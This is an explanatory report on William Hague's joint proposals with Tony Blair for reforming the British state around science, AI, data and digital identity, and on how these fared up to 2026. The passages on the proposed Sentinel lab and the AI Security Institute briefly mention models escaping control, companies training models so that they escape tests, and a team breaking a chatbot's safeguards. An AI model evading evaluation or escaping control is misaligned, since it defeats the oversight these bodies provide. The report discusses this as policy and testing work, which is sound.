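# William Hague on whether the British state can cope with AI, and how he would reform it

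## Reorganising Whitehall around science and technology: the February 2023 report

William Hague led Britain's Conservative Party from 1997 to 2001, served as foreign secretary from 2010 to 2014 and became chancellor of the University of Oxford in February 2025. Since 2023 he has argued, mostly in joint work with the former Labour prime minister Tony Blair, that the British state lacks the technical expertise, speed and infrastructure to govern artificial intelligence (AI) or use it well.

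The argument is about state capacity, a government's ability to make good decisions and carry them out. A country can have a good AI strategy but little state capacity if nobody in the responsible ministry can judge a supplier's claims, or if the technology is out of date by the time the money is approved. Hague's main target is therefore Whitehall, the ministries and senior civil service through which every UK government has to work.

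He and Blair spent four years as opponents in the House of Commons. Hague and Blair (2023), in *Science Is the Single Issue All Our Dreams Depend On*, a joint article for The Times, wrote that they had never guessed they would one day produce a report together. They gave urgency as their reason: the parties were still fighting over small changes to tax and spending while technology remade the economy, and a response would have to run through the 2020s whoever held office. On the same day, 22 February 2023, Blair's think tank, the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, published the report. William Hague's *Publications* page now lists seven, all under the series title "A New National Purpose":

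- *Innovation Can Power the Future of Britain* (February 2023)
- *AI Promises a World-Leading Future of Britain* (June 2023)
- *Leading the Biotech Revolution* (January 2024)
- *The UK's Opportunity to Lead in Next-Wave Robotics* (October 2024)
- *Accelerating UK Science in the Age of AI* (February 2025)
- *Biosecurity* (no date given)
- *A UK Quantum Strategy for Sovereignty and Scale* (no date given)

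Other people wrote most of the prose. James Phillips, one of the writers of the first report, named six more from Blair's and Hague's teams in *S&T*, a newsletter post. Blair and Hague signed the forewords and the joint articles, so those are the places to look for Hague's own phrasing. Staff wrote the detailed proposals, which Hague was willing to put his name to, and the Times article allowed that opinions could differ on the "precise prescriptions".

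### What the report found wrong with Whitehall

In *A New National Purpose*, Blair and Hague (2023) began by arguing that neither Parliament nor the civil service had or produced the expertise needed to judge technical programmes, and that repeated attempts to fix this had failed. Ministers come from Parliament, where they said very few members knew enough science or engineering, and they described the officials who advise ministers as largely generalists. The most striking example was the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry. Figures from the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies Whitehall, suggested that it had no dedicated science and technology staff.

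Blair and Hague complained that the Treasury, as well as setting the totals, controls how public bodies spend research money, in small separate pots and often one year at a time, so that it in effect decides national research strategy. It does this mainly through the business case, a document that a department must submit to justify spending before it gets the money. The document compares expected costs with expected benefits, under rules in a Treasury manual called the Green Book. This works tolerably for a hospital or a road, because officials know roughly what such things cost and how many people will use them. But nobody can honestly estimate the benefits of exploratory research, so applicants have to invent a number or propose something safer, and the system tends to fund research with predictable returns.

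Audit also adds a burden. The Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, one of Britain's most successful research institutes, once wrote a five-page progress report every five years. By 2023, according to Blair and Hague, the report had grown to 2,000 pages.

Much of the argument is based on the Vaccine Taskforce, the unit that secured Britain's Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 under the biotech investor Kate Bingham. It used advance market commitments, in which the government promises to buy a product before anyone knows whether it will work, giving the maker a reason to build capacity early. The taskforce backed several vaccines and accepted that some would fail. It could do this because ministers had exempted it from normal government processes. Blair and Hague called it a "sad fact" that the greatest success of the pandemic response needed such an exemption. They argued that the normal processes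 should change, and complained that no significant reform had followed.

### How the remedies would work

Blair and Hague call the rebuilt government the "strategic state", which would probably be smaller than today's and better at delivery. At its centre would be a new science and technology unit spanning Number 10 (the prime minister's office) and the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the other ministries. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had just created a Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Blair and Hague welcomed it but doubted that it could get the rest of Whitehall to act, since other departments held many of the necessary powers. The new unit would instead act with the prime minister's authority. Its staff would keep the whole government's research strategy in one place, advise the prime minister and cabinet directly, prepare the agendas of the cabinet committee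 on science, and remove obstacles for programme leaders, as Number 10 had for Bingham. The model was the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Some Treasury functions might move to the unit later.

The report proposes "executive ministers" to run large programmes. British ministers by convention sit in Parliament, so an outsider normally needs a seat in the House of Lords before taking office. A prime minister could instead appoint an expert to run one programme, much as Bingham ran hers, without the usual Lords appointment process.

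Below ministerial level, Blair and Hague wanted the state to hire technical people the way technology companies do. They said that world-class specialists expect employers to approach them with an offer, and that many will not sit through a six-month recruitment process. They wanted UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, to fill key director posts without the usual public procedure. They also wanted the top public laboratories to be exempt from the 2010 pay controls, which they argued were causing those laboratories to lose people they had trained.

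UKRI and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a smaller body that backs high-risk projects, would also receive core budgets for seven to ten years. Each would make a single business case for its whole programme and could then move money between years. Specialists, some from abroad, would judge whether a programme had gone well and budgeted responsibly. They would replace generalists applying the value-for-money criteria of the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog.

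The most original proposal was an Advanced Procurement Agency, a small public body that would buy unproven products and try them out in public services. Each of its programme managers would cover one area of those services, with wide discretion and permission to fail. In the report's example, a programme manager finds a promising tool for diagnostic screening and triage that is too risky for the health service to buy nationally. The manager pays for it and installs it in a single NHS trust, the local body that runs hospitals, to see whether it works with real patients and staff. Using one trust limits the loss if the tool fails. If it succeeds, the manager works with Whitehall to spread it, and the company has a reference customer it could not have won alone.

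The last step looks the hardest. When DSIT surveyed the public sector two years later, it found that each of the NHS's 209 hospital and other secondary-care bodies negotiated and bought its own computing infrastructure. After a successful trial in one trust, an agency might still have to persuade some 200 other buyers, and the proposal gave it no power over any of them.

### The evidence on technical staff

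That survey, DSIT's *State of digital government review* (2025), drew on more than 500 leaders in 120 public bodies, and it supports much of the diagnosis. Half of the civil service's campaigns to recruit digital and data staff failed in 2024, up from 22 per cent in 2019. A technical architect in government earned about £30,000 less than one in the private sector, though the gap for software developers was £5,000. Four of the 18 central bodies that DSIT checked had a digital leader on the executive committee, and the Treasury was not one of the four.

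Limits on headcount, which are meant to save money, had made it easier for departments to bring in contractors than to hire permanent staff. The average contractor cost £182,000 a year, about three times the £61,000 for the average public servant in the same field. DSIT added that departments also lose knowledge when contractors leave.

DSIT also found the business-case problem well outside research. Digital projects took so long to approve that their original assumptions could be out of date by delivery, and one organisation's rules required a £90 software licence to go to an assurance board. Blair and Hague had asked for special treatment for research, arguing that research is unusual. If the same rules also work badly for ordinary software, the problem is wider than they claimed in 2023, and exempting research would leave most of it unsolved.

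HM Treasury's *Chief Technology Officer* advert, with a closing date of 16 June 2026, offered a salary of between £69,820 and £77,000. The Stack's *HM Treasury needs a new CTO, the salary is below average* reported that the top of this range was almost half that of an equivalent Home Office job. The Spectator's comment piece *Whitehall isn't taking tech seriously* (2026) compared the salary with management consultants' fees, which were up to £5,500 a day for a mid-ranking consultant, or £77,000 for fourteen days.

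The Treasury advert suggests that the finance ministry still treats technology as an office service, and the complaint of 2023 was closer to that than to low pay as such. The job is to run the department's internal systems, mostly Microsoft products that outside suppliers operate, with a small team, and the advert mentions no part in judging research budgets. The salary comes with an employer's pension contribution of nearly 29 per cent, and Whitehall can evidently pay far more for a few senior people. *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG* (Dunton, 2026) reported on one such post in February, and DSIT's *Director General for Digital Transformation* (2026) advert offered £200,000 to £260,000 in April.

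The government wants one civil servant in ten to work in a digital or technology role by 2030, but the share is rising slowly. Murray (2026), in *Government Departments*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, gave it as 5.2 per cent in October 2025, up from 4.9 per cent that April. Including cyber and some other roles, the October share was 5.7 per cent. If growth continued at the April to October rate, even this wider share would be under 9 per cent at the end of 2030.

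A larger workforce would not settle who is in charge, either. Laura Gilbert, who used to run the government's AI incubator, told MPs that the people leading technical delivery are often career officials who have been "the director general of something else", according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026). In an earlier interview with Computing, *Government tech plans at risk from lack of civil service talent*, she said that, as a result, officials do not understand what they are buying and suppliers charge several times the real cost. Gilbert now works for Blair's institute, so she is hardly neutral, but the official survey supports her account. Only 28 per cent of the leaders surveyed thought their organisation had the skills to manage its suppliers' performance.

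### Accountability, public money and the vaccine precedent

The proposal for executive ministers is the most open to attack. Computer Weekly's *Tony Blair and William Hague call for a remade strategic state* described the post at the time as an "unelected technocratic minister". The report says only that such ministers would be "accountable to Parliament in the normal fashion". But ministers normally answer questions in the chamber they belong to. Someone who skips the Lords process would either enter that House by a new route, which the report does not describe, or sit in neither House, in which case committees could summon them but the chamber could not. It is also unclear how badly Britain needs the change, since Patrick Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, became science minister in 2024 through an ordinary peerage.

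Looser control of public money is the more serious worry, because DSIT's evidence supports the Treasury's side too and might well lead a finance minister to ask for more paperwork. Only 8 per cent of government AI projects had evidence of measurable benefits, and only 16 per cent had cost forecasts. In 2023, spending with the firms that run government systems exceeded the value of their contracts by more than half.

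Blair and Hague conceded that Treasury caution comes partly from a healthy wish to control spending, and they offered safeguards: foreign reviewers, light checkpoints on long budgets, and a ceiling for the new agency of under 2 per cent of procurement spending. That ceiling would still allow a large budget. Public bodies paid about £21 billion to outside digital suppliers and contractors in 2023, and 2 per cent of that alone would be £420 million, around twice ARIA's average yearly budget. Total procurement spending is larger still. A panel of physicists can judge whether a physics programme is good, but somebody in government has to decide whether the country would gain more by spending the money on hospitals.

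The report also relies heavily on one emergency. The Vaccine Taskforce had a single product to buy, a public desperate for it, clinical trials that would show clearly whether it worked, and the prime minister's full attention. Few public programmes have any of these. Blair and Hague did limit their claim, arguing that the taskforce's way of buying would suit fields where the science is already fairly well known and needs scaling up, the public benefit is huge and government can relax the rules. They also cited American precedents, from semiconductors in the 1960s to reusable rockets in the 2010s, but all of these were successes. To show that exemption from the normal rules caused the success, one would also want to know how often exempted programmes fail, and the report examines none that did. The vaccine case is a good argument for exempting some programmes, but a much weaker argument about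 what the normal rules should be.

### What governments adopted

Debbie McVitty, who reviewed the report for the higher-education site Wonkhe in 2023, accepted its general argument but found it "very hard to believe it will come to anything". She has been mostly right about the new institutions. There is no sign of executive ministers or of an Advanced Procurement Agency. The nearest thing to the agency is a Digital Commercial Centre of Excellence, which DSIT set up to help start-ups and small firms win government contracts, a narrower job than buying untried products. Civil Service World's *Government 'lacks capability' to address long-standing digital procurement issues* reported that MPs on the Public Accounts Committee doubted the centre could do even that.

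There has been more progress on hiring and pay. In March 2025 the Government Digital Service, the central team behind the GOV.UK website, secured approval for a new pay framework covering the most critical digital roles. Departments fund it by spending less on outside providers. By May 2026, 36 organisations had adopted it, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026). Departments can also skip open competition in some cases. The Civil Service Commission's *December 2025 Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (2026) records that DSIT made a two-year temporary appointment to a director's post in service transformation. The fast route Blair and Hague wanted therefore partly exists, though departments are still far from routinely hand-picking world experts.

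Research budgets now cover longer periods, though not seven or ten years. The government set a record £86 billion for public research from 2026 to 2030, according to *英国首相伯纳姆解散科技部 DSIT职能一分为三引发争议* (2026), an article about the end of DSIT on the Chinese business-news site Huxiu.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Blair and Hague welcomed in 2023, lasted about three and a half years. In July 2024 a new Labour government moved the Government Digital Service into it from the Cabinet Office. Trendall (2026), in *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*, reported that MPs later concluded that delays from this move, together with shifting priorities, had "hamstrung delivery", and that the Cabinet Office had been the right place for the service. In July 2026 Andy Burnham became prime minister and abolished DSIT. The Science, Innovation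 and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) notice confirms that DSIT's duties are going to three departments and that a new AI taskforce is planned.

AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office, where Blair and Hague wanted all science and technology policy to sit. Research went to an enlarged business department and the Government Digital Service to the culture department, which is close to the opposite of what they proposed. Huxiu noted that an earlier reorganisation of the business department took two years to work normally, and on that precedent the new arrangement would not do so until the summer of 2028.

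## Bringing AI expertise into government: the June 2023 report

The February 2023 report covered science and technology in general. Blair and Hague published their second joint report, which covered only AI, on 13 June 2023. Hardly anyone in government knew enough about the technology to advise on it, and the report addressed this weakness, which reorganising departments cannot fix. The text was credited to four authors, including James Phillips, who had also worked on the first report. In their own foreword, Blair and Hague wrote that Britain's response to AI was more likely than anything else to determine its future.

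### The quality of advice on AI

Blair and Hague argued that a government "cannot effectively regulate something it neither understands nor can predict". A regulator without expertise has to take a company's word for what a model can do and whether its safeguards work. They thought many AI companies had behaved responsibly so far, but saw no reason to assume this would continue. Competition gives companies a reason to put safety second, and a firm that controls the most advanced systems could become more powerful than the state.

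As evidence, they said that official advisers had not noticed transformers, the neural-network design behind modern chatbots, or the large language models (LLMs) that companies built with them, until ChatGPT was headline news. The latest AI strategies of the government, the University of Cambridge and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, had little or nothing on LLMs or on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. People in the industry, meanwhile, had predicted some of the advances and privately warned of major risks.

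Blair and Hague attributed this partly to academic fashion. Until about a decade earlier, few researchers took neural networks seriously, particularly in Britain, so the senior professors whom ministers would naturally consult had often made their names with other methods. Frontier research then moved into companies that could pay for enormous amounts of computing power. They compared the professors to the biochemists of the 1940s, whose approach to understanding life gave way to molecular biology in the 1950s.

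This claim is plausible but thinly documented. The report cites published strategies but quotes none of the advice that ministers actually received. The claim also benefits from hindsight. The report acknowledges that the consensus five years earlier was that creative work would be among the last things AI automated, so Whitehall's advisers were not alone in being caught out. People from the laboratories can certainly tell a minister more about today's models, but it is less clear whether they can forecast the next five years, and the report's other proposals allow for that uncertainty.

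### The taskforce, tours of duty and scenario exercises

Blair and Hague wanted to dissolve the AI Council, a committee of outside experts that advised ministers, and to give more weight to advice from the leading technology companies. Specialists would advise the prime minister directly through a joint team from Number 10 and the science department, which would work mainly on AI at first.

They placed most of their hopes in the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government had launched that April with £100 million. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as GPT-4, that other products build on.) They wanted its head to report directly to the prime minister, and the taskforce to choose its own staff and invest without Treasury business cases. If necessary, they thought, Parliament should pass a law giving it the freedoms of the Vaccine Taskforce.

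They did see that the vaccine precedent fitted AI badly, because an AI unit would first have to work out which problems were worth its time and would need far more cooperation from other ministries. They therefore proposed an exploratory phase, during which the taskforce could already invest, followed by a set of missions for the prime minister to approve. That is sensible, but it weakens the case for the exemption, because a unit that has not yet settled its missions is hard to hold to account.

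To staff it, technical experts and executives from AI companies would spend a year in government on a "tour of duty", a scheme that Blair and Hague took from the United States. Senior officials would in turn spend time in the companies. Government would get people with current knowledge whom it could never afford to employ for a whole career, but a year leaves little time to learn how Whitehall works and then change anything.

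Because nobody could predict precisely how AI would develop, officials and junior ministers would rehearse several possible futures. They would use methods such as wargames and "backcasting", which starts from an imagined outcome and works backwards to the decisions that would produce it. The Office for Artificial Intelligence, a policy unit, would run scenarios with every department and publish regular polls of outside experts. A national course, modelled on month-long defence courses in Finland, would bring in people from business, trade unions and charities.

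Governments often save money by signing longer contracts or buying equipment outright. Blair and Hague called these savings "inflexibility discounts" and thought they were a bad bargain while the technology was changing so fast.

### Sentinel

The most ambitious proposal was a national laboratory to test, understand and control advanced AI, for which they used the placeholder name Sentinel. It would have three objectives:

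1. Examine the most capable current models for dangers, develop ways to contain and control them, and work out regulation at the same time. Sentinel would keep some tests secret, so that companies could not train later models on them and so escape scrutiny.
2. Keep Britain and its partners close to the frontier in their understanding of AI, and advise them. For example, Sentinel might judge whether superintelligent systems were likely within two years, and help to coordinate a slowdown.
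3. Support other kinds of AI. Companies concentrate on LLMs because they can sell them, so public money would go towards designs that people could interpret and control more easily.

Blair and Hague also set four requirements for Sentinel, and warned that it would probably fail if any one was missing. The first was enough money, which they judged against the roughly £1 billion a year that Google DeepMind, the London-based AI company, had spent. They thought it better to fund nothing than to fund something too small to matter globally. Sentinel would also need the same freedom to hire and make deals as the research agency ARIA, a technical leader such as the head of a frontier company's laboratory, and security tight enough to stop dangerous models from leaking or escaping control.

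Blair and Hague based the design on the claim that "regulation is research; research is regulation". Most regulators can rely on fairly settled science. But researchers keep finding new abilities in AI models that companies have already built, so a regulator cannot simply write its tests down in advance and has to keep inventing them. The claim is right about testing but less convincing about the decisions that follow, because how much risk the public should bear and whether a company may release a model are questions for politics and law. Blair and Hague did propose a separate British regulator "in the medium term", with Sentinel as its source of expertise.

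Companies would at first pledge to hand over their code and other details of their models, which might become a legal duty if enough countries agreed. Within five years, Sentinel would become the "brain" of an international regulator. The plan was compared to CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries share, and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Sentinel would take over from the Alan Turing Institute, whose AI work Blair and Hague wanted to wind down. They argued that lack of money alone did not explain why the institute had fallen behind, since the open-source group EleutherAI and the Montreal institute Mila had made progress on fairly small budgets. The Turing would keep its work on digital twins, which are computer models of real objects and systems.

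### How the AI Security Institute compares

The nearest thing to Sentinel today is the AI Security Institute. Rishi Sunak announced it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the international summit at Bletchley Park. According to the OECD, it grew directly out of the taskforce. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it in February 2025. Kyle (2025) told MPs in a letter that "security" better described its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud.

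The AI Security Institute's funding falls far short of the requirement. The institute puts it at £66 million a year, about a fifteenth of the DeepMind figure. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) added £120 million in October, but even if the institute spent all of that in one year, the total would be under a fifth of £1 billion. However, the institute has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, which matters because computing was a large part of DeepMind's costs.

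Yet the British institute is globally relevant. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compared it with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and found that it had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with recent models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American one. Testing a model is evidently much cheaper than building one, so Blair and Hague probably overestimated what relevance would cost. Their figure makes more sense for Sentinel's third objective, inventing safer kinds of AI, which is not among the research areas the institute lists.

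Hiring has gone better than the report's pessimism about Whitehall suggested. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, many from leading companies. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reported that staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000, and that many had turned down multimillion-dollar packages for what some called a "tour of duty". The phrase is still used, though these people took government jobs rather than being lent by an employer for a year.

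The required technical leader is harder to find. Adam Beaumont, interim director in the first half of 2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. By November the institute had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). None of the three came from the leadership of a frontier laboratory. The closest matches were one level below the directors, among senior researchers who had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind.

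The institute also did not report directly to the prime minister, since it belonged to the science department until July 2026. It had an informal route through Jade Leung, who was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. The Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that she would give up both full-time posts at the end of September. The institute has moved to the centre of government, as Blair and Hague might have wished. But Ball (2026) pointed out in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that other AI work went to the culture and business departments, and that it was unclear how much of it the AI minister would oversee.

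The institute has gained good access to models, although it cannot compel companies to provide it. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it published findings within six days of the announcement. The Star also reported that the institute's researchers do not learn how companies train their best models, while the institute claims "privileged access to their development approaches". Perhaps companies describe their methods in general terms but withhold the details. Even so, the institute appears to have less access than was intended for Sentinel, which was meant to see the code.

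The widest gap is the institute's lack of legal powers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, praised its record but warned that its early access to models, which depends on companies' goodwill, was under threat. Ministers have been slow to change this. Asked about giving the institute binding functions, a minister replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). By August 2026 the AI minister was still defending voluntary testing but would not rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) set out ten gaps in the system, including the lack of statutory access to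 models and of a power to stop dangerous activity.

Sentinel would also have begun with voluntary pledges. Blair and Hague expected compulsory rules to follow once other countries had agreed, but three and a half years later these have not been introduced.

Other countries have copied the AI Security Institute, whereas Sentinel was meant to be a laboratory they would join. Cavanaugh and Camilleri counted similar bodies in ten other countries. In 2026 the institute announced a joint statement with Germany and a closer partnership with its Australian equivalent, but none of this makes it the core of an international regulator.

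The institute now gives the kind of advice that Blair and Hague found missing in 2023, when the complaint was that ministers learned about LLMs from the news. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the institute's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. Burnham was calling for an international agreement at the same time.

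### What the report can take credit for

The report cannot have prompted the government to create its AI taskforce, which was already two months old when the report appeared. Blair and Hague praised the government for creating it. Sunak has traced the institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who told him that AI's abilities were accelerating. The institute resembles the report's proposed Sentinel and was announced only five months later, but a government that already had an AI taskforce and had heard that warning might well have built a testing body anyway.

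The proposals that went beyond what ministers were already doing are a better test of the report's influence. Britain has no billion-pound laboratory, no compulsory testing and no large public programme to invent alternatives to LLMs. The AI Council appears to have closed in 2023, as the report recommended, but ministers had less use for it anyway once they had a new taskforce.

The Alan Turing Institute, whose AI work Blair and Hague wanted to end, is still running and still works on AI. After a bad few years in which some critics called for its closure, a midterm review found "positive progress", according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026). The institute's head, George Williamson, now argues that Britain needs its own AI because foreign suppliers could cut off theirs, according to Stan (2026), in *UK can’t rely on AI that could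 be switched off*. His argument is close to Blair and Hague's worry about dependence on American companies.

Blair and Hague's contribution was probably political. A former Labour prime minister and a former Conservative leader had jointly backed a public body to examine frontier AI, and when Labour took office in 2024 it kept the institute Sunak had set up. There is no evidence that the report caused this, but it can only have made the decision easier.

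### The risk of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Its staff may have come from that industry, hope to return to it, or depend on it for information. The June 2023 plan would have encouraged all of this by closing a council of outside experts, giving companies more say, and placing their executives for a year in the teams that make policy.

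Blair and Hague proposed two safeguards. They wanted a code of conduct for the tours of duty, but not an "onerous" one, because they feared months of paperwork. They also wanted more research in the public sector, to give government expert advice free of conflicts of interest.

The light code is the weaker of the two. It could make people declare their shares but do little about an official who expects to return to OpenAI next spring. The institute's best-known example is Ian Hogarth, its chair and an early investor in Anthropic, who went much further than a light code would require and sold his stake after joining. The Star put Anthropic's value at about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and reported that it could soon reach $900 billion. Few people would make that sacrifice, so a government cannot base its recruitment policy on it.

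Public research capacity is a better answer, and the institute's record supports it. Its staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, and one team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Without people who have worked in the laboratories, government would have to rely on the companies' own tests, which would be a worse dependence. But companies generally want to hear about such flaws so they can fix them. A finding that ought to delay a profitable launch would test the institute's independence more, and the institute has no power to delay one. It also keeps much of its research private, so outsiders cannot easily check how it handles unwelcome results.

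Neither safeguard deals with access to the models. If a company can withdraw access whenever it likes, the institute has a reason to stay on good terms with it, however honest the institute's staff are. A legal right to test would remove much of that pressure, so the objection is an argument for the compulsory powers that Blair and Hague left for later. Meanwhile, the state is relying more on the companies. The October package from HM Treasury included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which OpenAI and Anthropic are to support with up to £200 million in credits for their models.

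## Data, digital identity and computing power

When the first joint report came out, Hague told BBC radio that Britain had to "redesign the state around technology", according to Finextra's *Tony Blair and William Hague call for digital identity cards*. That would take more than hiring experts, because a benefits office or a hospital can do little with AI if the records it needs are held in other bodies' systems, if nobody can be sure which citizen a record belongs to, or if there are no machines to run the models on. Blair and Hague therefore treated data, digital identity and computing power as the foundations for everything else.

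### A benefit that nobody applies for

The June 2023 report gave the example of Austria, where family-benefit payments start within days of parents registering a birth. British parents have to claim child benefit, so that benefit is a good test of what a similar service in Britain would need.

Once the registrar records the birth, the registrar's systems must be able to share the record with those of HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority that pays child benefit. HMRC must also match the mother on the birth record to the right taxpayer and bank account. Names and addresses are poor evidence because people share and change them, but a digital identity would confirm the match. Software then checks eligibility using information the government already holds, such as where the parents live and whether anyone else is claiming for the child, and HMRC sends the money.

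Blair and Hague expected AI to weigh more circumstances than fixed rules can, estimate how likely someone is to qualify, and pass doubtful cases to an official. Such estimates could help find people who are missing out on a benefit, but they are a poor way to decide who gets one, since a family is either legally entitled to child benefit or not. Simple cases mainly need joined-up records, which ordinary software could check, so the records are worth fixing however good AI becomes.

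Blair and Hague wanted Parliament to adopt the Once-Only principle, a legal rule that government may not ask citizens for information it already holds. The rule was meant to make departments cooperate, since they would have to get that information from each other. Estonia has such a rule, and a data-exchange layer called X-Road that connects public bodies' systems.

Events in March 2026 showed why they thought a law was necessary. Press reports suggested that the health and education secretaries would not supply some of the data that the government's digital ID scheme required, and a Conservative peer asked whether the policy could "get off the ground", according to *Digital ID* (2026), Hansard's official record of the debate. A Once-Only law would have made it harder for the secretaries to refuse. But a health secretary might have a good reason to refuse if patients would tell their doctors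 less once they thought other departments could read their records. Any such law would therefore have to specify which records it covered.

Mistakes would also spread further under Once-Only, because several departments would rely on the same record. When each department collects its own information, an error in one file tends to stay there. In a debate in October 2025, Baroness Bennett of the Green Party described a doctor who had lived in Britain for 20 years and could not travel to a conference because an IT error prevented the doctor from linking identity documents to an online visa account. The minister replied that no system would be free of errors (Hansard, 2025). That is true, so a quick way to correct them is essential to the design.

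### Public data and health records

Blair and Hague wanted government to treat its data as a competitive asset. As evidence, they cited ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that drove progress in computer vision, and Common Crawl and The Pile, collections of text that did the same for language models. They estimated that such data sets cost hundreds of thousands of pounds to make and produced billions in value for other people. They proposed a "Future of Data Challenge", in which a small, mostly technical team would ask the public which data sets it most wanted and then pay for the best, with private investors sharing the cost.

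They added that Britain might keep the benefits "solely or primarily" for itself. That fits badly with the examples of ImageNet and Common Crawl, which created so much value because researchers anywhere could use them. A data set reserved for British users might still be worth having, but it would be unlikely to create as much value.

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised something similar, a National Data Library to open up public data for research and better services. At the start of 2026 it was still mostly a plan, though the need for it remained. In *Britain's plans for digital IDs don't go far enough*, Seth's (2025) interview for the foreign-policy institute Chatham House, the researcher Rowan Wilkinson described the familiar problem of one department holding data that another needs.

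Health data offered the largest potential gains. Blair and Hague cited a 2019 Ernst & Young estimate that NHS data could be worth up to £10 billion a year. They expected about 90 per cent of NHS trusts to have electronic records by the end of 2023, but the systems came from more than 60 suppliers and could not exchange data. NHS England was about to buy a federated data platform, software that leaves records in local databases and connects them through a single interface. Blair and Hague thought one national system would probably be better, because it would impose common standards on what hospitals record. This is reasonable, since software that connects databases cannot supply information that a hospital never collected.

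NHS England bought the federated platform anyway, giving a contract worth up to £330 million to a group led by the American data company Palantir in November 2023. In its 10 Year Health Plan of July 2025, the government then promised a single patient record, which is close to what Blair and Hague wanted but does not require a single database. Ministers had reason to be cautious about a single database. Blair's own government began a national NHS computing programme in 2002, and the coalition announced in 2011 that it would dismantle the programme, after billions of pounds of spending.

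Patients have also resisted data sharing before. NHS England closed care.data, a scheme to pool family doctors' records, in 2016 after complaints about consent and companies' access to the data. Blair and Hague nevertheless suggested charging life-sciences firms for access to national health data and using the money for public research. They praised secure data environments, in which approved researchers can study anonymised records without taking a copy away. These reduce the risk of a leak but do not address patients' objections to companies profiting from their records.

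### Digital identity, from proposal to cancellation

Blair and Hague called for "digital ID for every citizen" in their joint Times article, as UKTN's *Tony Blair and William Hague call for state-backed digital IDs* (2023) reported. Hague's party had previously opposed identity cards. Blair's government passed an Identity Cards Act in 2006, and the 2010 Conservative manifesto called Labour's approach to privacy "intrusive, ineffective and enormously expensive". The coalition in which Hague was foreign secretary repealed the Act later that year, when only 15,000 cards were in circulation, according to the Institute for Government's *Digital ID cards*.

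The 2023 design differed from those cards and the national register behind them. The government would issue credentials, such as proof of age or the right to work, and citizens would keep them in a digital wallet. Other bodies could issue others, such as university degrees. Blair and Hague called the system decentralised and wanted it to use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it.

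Suppose a pub has to check that a customer is over 18. The customer's phone holds a date of birth that the government has digitally signed. The phone computes a proof that this date is more than 18 years ago, and the pub's device checks the proof using the government's published public key. The pub learns only that the customer is over 18, whereas a driving licence would also reveal their name, address and date of birth. The pub's device need not contact a government computer, so no official record of the visit has to exist.

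Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced a digital ID scheme in September 2025 on a different basis. By the end of the Parliament, everyone would need the ID to prove their right to work, and he presented the scheme as a way to tackle illegal migration. When peers objected, the minister Patrick Vallance quoted Hague's remark that "Arguments against digital ID are paper thin". Nearly three million people signed a petition against it.

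In January 2026 the government dropped its plan to make workers use its digital ID, though checks on the right to work would still be digital and mandatory, as Full Fact's *Digital ID* (2026) explained. Ministers then described a voluntary service that would make public services easier to use, and began a consultation. Andy Burnham, who had worked on the earlier ID cards as a junior minister, cancelled the scheme in July, two days before becoming prime minister. By then a cross-party committee of MPs had called it a "fiasco", according to Reuters' *Next UK prime minister Andy Burnham drops digital ID scheme* (2026).

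PoliticsHome's *Confusion In Whitehall Over Burnham Plan To Scrap Digital ID* (2026) reported that the new government was scrapping digital ID but keeping the GOV.UK app, the One Login service for signing in to public services, and the Government Wallet, with a digital driving licence expected shortly. The state had spent about £15 million on the cancelled part, against a forecast of £1.8 billion over three years. In *Andy Burnham's ID card surprise is very unsurprising*, Dunlop and Rutter expected private verification firms to carry on as before. Blair and Hague had argued against leaving government credentials to a market of private providers.

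Dunlop and Rutter, writing for the Institute for Government, blamed the failure mostly on how Number 10 made the policy. It worked in secret, with no manifesto commitment and no budget, and never explained why employers who ignore paper documents would check digital ones. Public opinion had been more favourable beforehand. Biometric Update's *UK press won over on digital ID* cited a survey in which 53 per cent supported a national scheme and 19 per cent opposed it. Blair and Hague had argued for digital ID mainly because it would be convenient and help target services better, so the collapse of an immigration measure is fairly weak evidence about the wallet they proposed.

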